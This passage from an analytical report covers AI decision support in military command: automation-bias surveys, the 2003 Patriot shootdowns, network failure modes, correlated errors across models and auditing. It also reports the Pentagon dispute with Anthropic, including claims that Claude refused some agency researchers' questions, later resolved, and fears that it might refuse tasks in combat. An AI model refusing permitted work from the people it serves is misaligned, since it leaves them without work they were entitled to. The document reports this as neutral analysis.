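By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 per cent ranges for the model estimates do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public).

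Skill is a more serious alternative explanation. A score of 52 per cent on a question with two answers is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill does not fully explain it. But the cadets also differed in sex and nationality, and answered three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the gap.

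The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion. About half of the trials offered correct advice, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, because the cadets got 77 per cent right without help and must often have agreed with the advice already. The count seems to include people who kept a correct first answer. Similarly, the figures for wrong advice do not capture cases where the AI repeated a participant's own mistake, because the participant could not switch to an answer they had already given. Those cases matter a great deal in targeting, where software may repeat an error that is already in the analyst's database.

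The survey's description of the adviser also affected the cadets. They changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public's figures were almost the same in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but it could make officers easier to mislead if a supplier exaggerates its tests.

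Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which describes invented systems that differ in several features at once and measures how each feature affects people's answers. Technical, operational and oversight features all influenced the officers' trust. His design for battlefield systems varied nine attributes, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*. Lushenko (2024), in a Brookings Institution commentary also titled *Trust but verify*, reports that service members questioned the merits of working with such machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Surveys like these can show which safeguards officers say they want, but a sceptical officer may still approve whatever the system recommends when tired.

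None of these surveys can reproduce combat. Participants spent a few minutes on the task (a median of 12 for the cadets), with no commander waiting and nobody's life at risk. They also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an MSS user sees a detection already marked. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A system that is right 98 per cent of the time might therefore produce a higher rate of misplaced trust than the survey did.

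### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries into the US Army's Patriot missile system provide evidence from wartime use. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries defended troops against ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The system operated largely automatically, under human supervision.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But US batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley (2007), who studied the cases for the Army Research Laboratory, calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that these were two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

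The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The main public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

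The crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as a friend and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

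The crew also lacked network links because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace and had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an article on an Australian Army website, adds that the aircraft flying with the Tornado had working identification equipment.

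This counts in favour of integration, because the crew could not question the computer's label without other evidence, and a working link could have supplied it. A person had approved the shot, as the rules required. US Central Command found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

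Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds. The British figure seems more reliable because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, though the two figures may measure different intervals. Even a minute would have left the crew little time to do more than accept or reject the label.

The second case shows that network links can pass on mistakes. On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two missiles fired, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

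Central Command's summary does not explain why both batteries were wrong. But they were operating the same kind of system, so their reports were probably not independent. A link to someone who knew where the Navy's aircraft were would have been more useful than a link to another Patriot battery.

Coalition flights also outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights and nine missiles. If one flight in 10,000 had looked like a missile, the crews would have seen about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. The board recommended more control for operators, better identification equipment and better data sharing between air-defence systems. It noted that the identification equipment had already performed poorly in many exercises.

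Many earlier decisions had shaped how the operators worked. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". An officer who has lost those skills still has the authority to refuse a recommendation, but may no longer know when to refuse.

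### Remedies and how to test them

The Army tested one set of remedies on Patriot itself. It changed the software and moved firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, with a better view of the airspace. In a 2006 trial, Hawley found that friendly-fire errors, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" despite the larger team and better information. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the trial did not test how well the new arrangement would work with properly trained people.

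This matters for CSET's proposal to certify units as well as software, because a certificate based on attendance would have passed the crews in that trial. A better one would test whether the people who will work together can find errors in a realistic list at wartime speed, and whether they can refuse a senior officer who is pressing them to approve. It should expire when the software changes substantially or key people leave. The West Point results are some evidence that military education helps, but they come from comparing existing groups, not from testing certification.

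In a blind second review, the second person sees the evidence but not the first reviewer's verdict or the software's ranking. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs against automation bias make people check the output independently. The cadets also had to judge the aircraft before they saw any advice, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped. Hiding the verdict helps little if both reviewers read the same outdated record. Reviewing all 1,000 targets twice would also cut the time for each review from 43 minutes to about 22, while repeating the review for only the 100 riskiest would leave about 39.

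A team assigned to argue against targets avoids the penalty for refusing, because finding objections is its job. If four of the 20 staff form such a team and spend two hours on each target, they can examine 72 targets. The other 16 have about 35 minutes per target. The team needs its own access to images and local information, or it can only argue about the wording of the file. Commanders may also learn to ignore people who object to everything, so the team should be able to report that it found no good objection.

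Testers can deliberately plant errors in records to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare, and to measure what share of errors a team catches. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated share is 80 per cent, with a plausible range of about 67 to 89. Planted errors can also show whether two reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors. Both will miss about four of the same errors if their reviews are independent, and up to 20 if they share a blind spot.

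A headquarters can use this method to compare the other remedies by giving similar lists to teams with and without a blind review or an opposing team. It should also plant valid targets that look suspicious, since a team could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting everything. The tests should run on a separate copy of the network, because a planted target that reached a firing unit could kill someone. NORAD's false alarm of 1979 began with test data in a live system.

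Limiting the number of targets protects the time for reviewing each one. At 43 minutes per target, a reviewer can check about 16 in a 12-hour shift, so 20 reviewers can check about 320 a day. That is slightly below the average pace of the war with Iran and less than a third of the pace on the first day. Commanders would object that the enemy can move or recover while targets wait, and for mobile launchers they would often be right. They could respond by assigning more reviewers or putting urgent targets first. The limit can't apply to a battery with a missile coming towards it, but it can apply to planned strikes on buildings. Any building not reviewed by the end of the shift should move to the next day's list.

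## Keeping command working when a part, a link or a supplier fails

An officer checking a recommendation depends on the same network that delivers it. She needs a working link to get a new picture of the target or to speak to the guard who walks past it. If the link fails, a hurried headquarters may press her to approve the request from what is already on her screen.

### Where a unified network can stop

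A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system. At least seven things could play that role on the training range, and a spare may not help:

| What fails | What users lose | Why the spare may fail too |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | New reports and the route for orders | Both radios use the same relay mast |
| Data centre | Every program that runs there | The second centre is on the same power grid |
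| Login service | Access to software that still works | Both data centres check passwords with it |
| Software update | Whatever the faulty code controls | The spare computers installed the same update |
| Shared database | Some or all of the correct records | The backup copies an error within seconds |
| AI model | Detections and summaries, or their accuracy | Every headquarters uses the same model |
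| Supplier | Repairs, updates or permission to use the product | The supplier's other products come under the same contract |

The parts also depend on one another. Sending a request to the guns might require a communications link, a data centre, the login service, the database and a model. If each of the five works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the headquarters will be unable to send requests this way for a total of nearly 18 days a year.

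Some failures are easy to miss. People notice at once when they can't log in, but a map that has stopped receiving reports can look like a quiet front. A common remedy is for each part to send a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds, so that the screen can show a warning when the messages stop. NORAD's false alarm of June 1980 is a good reason to give heartbeats a format that no program could mistake for a report.

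### Why a second link helps less than expected

Suppose the corps has two links to the gun battery, and each is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year.

But the two links may share a power supply, a software version or a trench for their cables. Reliability engineers allow for such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. It divides each link's failures into a share b that hits both links together and a remainder that hits each link separately. If q is the share of time that one link is down, both are down for about:

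(1 − b)²q² + bq

The q² term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the bq term covers failures with a shared cause. When q is 1 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the result is about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the figure for independent links.

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Both links down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.020% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 0.059% | 5.2 |
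| 10% | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| 20% | 0.206% | 18.1 |

With shared causes at 10 per cent, a third link with the same weakness would save only about 40 minutes of downtime a year, because a shared cause would take down all three links. Halving shared causes to 5 per cent would save more than four hours without adding a link. A force with money for only one improvement should usually make its two links less alike, for example by running one over a landline and the other by radio.

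The value of b is hard to measure because joint failures are rare and few organisations have recorded enough of them. It also varies in war, because an enemy will look for whatever the links share and, if he finds it, can take down both when he chooses. Peacetime figures are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

Backups also fail for mundane reasons, such as a flat battery, an expired password, or the transfer of the only person who knew the procedure to another unit. The backup may also have too little capacity. If the main link carries 100 messages a minute and the backup can carry only 20, moving all the traffic across will jam the backup unless there is a way to decide which messages go first.

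### Outages in Ukraine and in American aviation

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces, among others. Viasat reported the following month that the attackers had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent genuine management commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory.

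The attack on Viasat's network disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, although the satellite was undamaged. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but more than a month after the attack it was still replacing modems and had shipped nearly 30,000. In Germany, operators lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing electricity because they could run automatically.

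The effect on Ukraine's forces is less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said in March 2022 that there was a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the military mainly used landlines and had the satellite link as a backup, which limited the damage. He had reasons not to reveal a weakness, so neither statement is conclusive. A command network could be attacked by the same route. Attackers can use a channel that updates every device to disable them all, so builders should limit how many devices one command can reach at a time.

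Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025 without being attacked. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had carried out missions without a video feed. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that relying on cloud services to command units was a huge risk. He wanted more local connections that work without the internet.

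Ukraine had tens of thousands of Starlink terminals. Spare terminals protect a unit well against the loss of a single dish, which is the usual danger at the front, but they did not help when a fault occurred in the core software. Public accounts do not show how many missions failed or whether anyone died as a result.

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for about four hours after radar and communications feeds became unstable across much of the country. Preliminary findings trace the failure to the installation of one router, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, says in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* (Wilkinson, 2026). A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and given up.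 He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages that spread from a backup copper line through the network.

The parties disagree about who was to blame. L3Harris cited an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. According to MeriTalk, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it the vendor's error and said the router itself was sound. Bedford said the episode had also exposed a design flaw, and Duffy acknowledged that the FAA should have overseen the contractor better. On 2 December Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate. All three had a stake in who was blamed. L3Harris earns roughly $1 billion from the FAA for maintaining the network, and the department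 was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

Whichever account is right, the backup line spread the fault, so testers of a command network should check what happens when a main line partly fails, as well as when it fails completely. The network also mixed old and new equipment, as the Army's will for years, and the FAA still has thousands of routers to convert. A trial installation on a separate copy of the network, with both types of router and a damaged line, might have exposed the problem in October.

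When a system fails, air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground while engineers look for the fault, and aircraft already flying can still land safely. A headquarters can also postpone a planned strike on a building, but it can't delay its response to an incoming missile, so its air defence needs a way to keep working during the fault.

### The dispute over Claude

A network can also lose a working part because of a dispute between the buyer and the supplier. The American company Anthropic, which had supplied the US government since 2024, makes Claude, the language model in MSS. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a copy of a BBC report, describes Anthropic as the first advanced AI company to have its tools in agencies that do classified work.

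The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that both categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate every use with the company or accept Claude blocking one unexpectedly.

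In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that no company should dictate policies that go beyond what Congress has passed. He was also worried about the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. After the US raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, according to Fortune (2026), but Palantir and the Pentagon saw a possible threat to their access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a task in the next fight, and said the leadership then realised that it had no alternative.

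On 27 February, one day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic called the move unlawful and sued.

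Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on one. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says the majority did not think this second statute required hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority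 found it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in action. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

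Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted from three earlier cases that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

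The Pentagon reasonably argues that an unexpected refusal in combat is a failure like any other. But testers can look for refusals before deployment, just as they look for wrong labels, by giving the model several hundred varied, lawful tasks. They would also need to include tasks it should refuse, such as a strike on a hospital. The designation also created an operational risk because it required staff to replace a tool they were using in a war.

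Changing suppliers may not end the argument over terms either. OpenAI, one of the replacements, says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Michael has said that the new suppliers accept all lawful uses. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's limits only repeat what it believes the law already requires, but the two sides could still disagree about a particular operation.

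In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said its terms of service also prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. The prohibitions he described are much broader than the two exclusions in earlier accounts of the dispute, and are hard to reconcile with Claude's long use inside Maven.

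### Replacing a model inside a working system

"We were single-threaded on one vendor," Michael said in May, meaning that everything ran through one company. He said in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) that he could not simply switch on other models, because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work. By then the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI developers. In September he said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might also have fallen behind its competitors.

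Accounts conflict on how quickly the change took place. The Marine Corps said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Michael told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven part had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September, including for military operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in MSS. On 5 October an official said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael may have meant Maven's main functions while some users kept older workflows, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

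If the October statement is correct, removal took just over seven months, about five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in a report carried by WDEZ, a US radio station, that certifying a replacement for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon may have found a faster route, or Saunders may have been thinking of a more thorough process. There is no public record of what tests the new models passed before they went into Maven.

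Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the experiments on automation bias, told the BBC that the delay showed these models were not "plug and play". Users build habits around a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. An interviewee in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias just after the switch, because people would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He was defending his own decision, and neither users' preferences nor a model's speed shows how accurate it is.

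Even with several models to choose from, MSS users still depend on Palantir, because they reach every model through its platform. If the platform fails, or the Pentagon falls out with Palantir, having more models would help little.

### Several suppliers, similar mistakes

A force with several suppliers can keep working when one of them has an outage or a contract dispute. Asking two models and trusting them when they agree protects well against wrong answers only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

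Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. In one test, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose at random. In a second test, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance.

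Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, because good models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. They would not explain why models also shared errors when Kim and colleagues had them rate job applicants, though the human ratings used as the standard there are rough too.

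Different brand names are poor evidence that two models are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong options at random, they would agree on a wrong answer about once in 300 questions. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure. Both models are then wrong on 5.5 questions in 100, and if they pick the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, they agree on a wrong answer about ten times in 300 questions. A user who treats agreement as proof will be misled ten times as often as in the first case. Comparing the models is still worthwhile, because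 it would expose about two-thirds of the first model's mistakes.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If each forecaster's errors have the same variance, averaging n of them multiplies that variance by:

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

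Here ρ is the correlation. For three independent forecasters the result is 0.33, so averaging removes two-thirds of the variance. With a correlation of 0.77 the result is 0.85, so averaging removes only 15 per cent. Averaging the forecasts of three humans with a correlation of 0.2 would remove about 53 per cent.

Taking a majority vote among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. The study attributes this to shared errors, though weaker models outvoting the best one may also have contributed.

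None of these tests used military software or secret data, so the exact figures won't apply to military systems. A force can measure the overlap for itself by planting errors, as it would to test human reviewers.

### Licences and dependent allies

Armed forces often license software instead of owning it, which means they can use it on stated terms for a stated period. Licensing saves a force from having to employ its own developers and gives the supplier a reason to keep improving the product. But when the agreement ends, a service that runs on the supplier's computers can stop the same day. A copy on the force's own servers may keep working until a licence key expires, though there may be nobody who can repair it or adapt it to new threats.

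A force should plan for a dispute with its supplier, or the supplier's withdrawal, before signing the contract. The contract can guarantee continued use for, say, two years after a dispute, and require the supplier to hand over the force's data in a format that rival products can read. It can also place the source code in escrow, meaning that a third party holds the code and releases it if the supplier withdraws. Suppliers will charge for such terms. Escrow is worth little unless the force has engineers who can turn the code into a working system, so they should try doing this about once a year.

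Allies that use a foreign company's systems depend on both the company and its government. In March 2025 the US suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. The satellites and software kept working normally, but the US government temporarily cut off Ukrainian accounts in a US imagery programme, as the satellite company Maxar confirmed.

Poland signed a five-year deal for MSS, estimated to cost $300 million, on 27 November 2026. Its defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys", according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter that relays other outlets. The newsletter objects that hosting the servers does not determine who writes and updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. The objection seems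 right, because local servers protect Poland against a cut cable or a locked account, but much less against losing software updates.

Kosiniak-Kamysz replied to the critics that no European company could offer the same capabilities, and that a system NATO already uses would bring Poland closer to the alliance. France, by contrast, said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier. An ally that buys its own system depends less on a foreign supplier but risks having trouble exchanging data with the others in a war. Buying MSS while keeping a national map and message system for emergencies would reduce both risks, but the country would have to maintain two systems and train people on each.

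### Working without the network

A degraded mode is a planned way of working with some functions, links or data missing. The plan should specify who may start it, because a unit cannot receive permission over a dead link.

The simplest preparation is to keep a local copy of the most important data. The brigade on the training range might store the map, friendly positions and the no-strike list on its own server, together with a small recognition model. The copy starts to go out of date as soon as the link fails. During an outage as long as Starlink's in 2025, a vehicle driving at 20 kilometres an hour could travel 50 kilometres from its last recorded position. The software should draw a growing circle around each friendly unit's last recorded position and treat the ground inside it as possibly occupied. Local copies cost money for servers and maintenance staff. An enemy who captures one also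 learns where friendly units were, so the brigade needs encryption and a quick way to erase the data.

Paper maps and voice radio can keep the most urgent work going without a server, but slowly. Suppose the software handles 60 requests an hour, but sending one by radio and hearing it read back takes five minutes, so one radio channel handles 12 an hour. After a four-hour outage like the FAA's, 192 of the 240 requests would still be waiting. Staff therefore need to agree in advance what goes first, such as medical evacuations and warnings about friendly troops. They must also reprint the maps and call signs regularly, and accept more copying errors than the software would make.

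Commanders can also delegate authority before the links fail. A written order might let a battery defend itself against an attacking aircraft but forbid it to start any planned strike it did not already have permission for. Delegation lets a disconnected unit keep acting, but the people making the decisions have just lost the wider picture. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had authority to fire in self-defence and no working network link. Rules for a disconnected unit should therefore be narrower wherever a mistake would kill people the unit can't see. The authority should expire after a set time, and a loss of contact alone should never activate permission for a wider attack. Otherwise a broken cable could start one, or an enemy could jam the link to provoke one.

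All of this depends on practice. A unit can switch the system off for one day in each 20-day training month, about 5 per cent of its training time. That leaves less time for learning to use the software well, and busy commanders will be tempted to cancel the drill. The Patriot officers' aircraft-tracking skills had faded after 12 years of other training, which is a reason to keep the drill.

Useful drills vary what fails. Organisers might cut the radio link one month, and the next month disable the login service while everything else runs, or stop updating the on-screen map without telling anyone. They measure how long the staff take to notice, how many urgent requests get through and how many contain errors. Live units should be able to end the drill at once if a real emergency occurs. At least once a year, the headquarters should also run for a week on its backup language model, because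 nobody can count on a replacement that has never been used.

An outage drill should end with reconnection, which is often harder than the outage itself. If 1,000 users log in within the same minute, they may bring the service down again, so units should return in groups. The brigade and the corps will hold different versions of the same records. If the brigade recorded during the outage that a truck had gone, a program that keeps only the corps's version will show the truck on the map again.

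## Recording and auditing what the system did

If a program keeps only the corps's version of a record after an outage, it deletes the evidence of what the brigade knew at the time. Planners may never need the brigade's version, but an investigator would need it to learn why the brigade held its fire. The network has to save this evidence while it operates, because nobody can predict which recommendation someone will ask about months later.

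### Security, performance and accountability

A security audit establishes who viewed or changed what. It needs a record of logins, file views, edits and changes to settings, each with a name and a time. If somebody copies 4,000 target records on a Sunday night, the auditor can find the account that was used.

A performance audit measures how often the advice was right. It does not need names, but it does need the outcomes of all recommendations, including the ones people rejected. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. Reviewers reject 60 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones, which leaves 860 right and 40 wrong. An auditor who looks only at approved recommendations will find that almost 96 per cent were right. The software was right only 90 per cent of the time, so the auditor will give it credit for the reviewers' work in catching its mistakes.

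An accountability audit examines who made a particular decision and why. Auditors can't establish this from good average performance or from a clean security log, which may show only that an authorised officer approved the wrong target from her own account.

Using one set of records for all three can also make people less candid. Staff may stop writing down doubts if they expect the records to end their careers. After aircraft accidents, the US armed forces run a safety investigation separate from the legal one. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them. A performance audit could work the same way, with names removed.

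An audit of a military network may not examine what the system did. GAO (2026) audited the Army's new battlefield network from January 2025 to August 2026, but it reviewed the schedule and cost estimates. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations and said that the Army now has a schedule up to fiscal 2032, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026).

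### Reconstructing one recommendation

On 14 May, the software on a training range recommends firing at an old truck. A captain approves, and the shell destroys a delivery lorry in what is now the visitor car park. The driver is in the range office, so nobody is hurt. An investigator receives the case in November.

| What the system saved | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|
| Input records, with dates and sources | The truck's entry relied on a photograph from 2 February, 101 days old. A drone picture from 14 May showed a lorry at the same spot |
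| Model and software versions | Version 4.2 of the recognition model, which nobody had tested on car parks |
| Settings and prompts | An administrator had raised the age at which old evidence triggers a warning from 90 days to 180. An officer had asked a language model to "summarise the case for this target" |
| Scores | 71 per cent for "truck" |
| Options not shown | The software ranked six options and displayed three. The fourth was to send the drone round again |
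| The user's screen | "Truck, confirmed by recent imagery", with no percentage and no warning |
| Edits | A sergeant had deleted the word "possible" at 10:31 |
| Approvals | The captain approved the request 38 seconds after opening it and did not open the picture |
| Outcome | A picture from 11:05 showed a burnt-out lorry between parked cars |

The model had found only a truck in the drone picture, and nothing established that it was the practice target, although the picture and the database entry seemed to confirm each other. The captain was hasty, but she saw little on her screen that gave her reason to be careful. The administrator had raised the warning age because half the list was showing warnings, and he had never heard of this target.

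To find out which of these facts mattered, the investigator can load the saved inputs and versions onto a separate copy of the system and change one thing at a time. If she puts the warning age back to 90 days, a warning appears. Restoring the word "possible" doesn't change the ranking, so the sergeant's edit affected only what the captain read. Neither test shows that the captain would have heeded a warning. The commanders in CNN's account of the war with Iran reportedly saw alerts and went ahead.

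The investigator also has to look outside the system, because the network has no record of information that never reached it. For example, a guard may have noted the new car park in a paper logbook in March.

Limited storage is a weak reason for not keeping all this. If each saved recommendation takes 20 megabytes and the system produces 1,000 an hour, the rate the NGA's director gave for Maven, a year's records would take up about 175 terabytes. That would fit on nine large hard drives, or 18 with a second copy. Complete drone footage takes far more space, so the system might keep only the frames the model used.

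### How the evidence gets lost

After the accident, the range office rightly changes the truck's entry to "car park". If the database keeps only current values, this correction erases the best evidence of what went wrong. Automatic deletion can do the same, since a log that keeps entries for 90 days will have none left from the accident by November. Someone therefore needs the authority to freeze all records of an incident on the day it happens.

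By November, the supplier may have replaced the recognition model several times. An investigator would then need a stored copy of version 4.2, because a newer model might label the lorry correctly and make the captain look careless. The same problem could affect a replay of the target list of February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir has since added checks for flawed intelligence to MSS, so a replay on today's software might show warnings that nobody saw at the time. To repeat a language-model step from that month, investigators might need Claude, which the Pentagon says it has stopped using.

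The same language model can give different answers to the same request. Developers usually let the model choose its words partly at random, but turning this off does not always make the answers identical. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The answers varied because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. A computer that works out (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. The order of such sums inside the model depended on how many other requests the server was handling. After the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A force can use this method for testing, but it should also save the exact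 text that the officer read.

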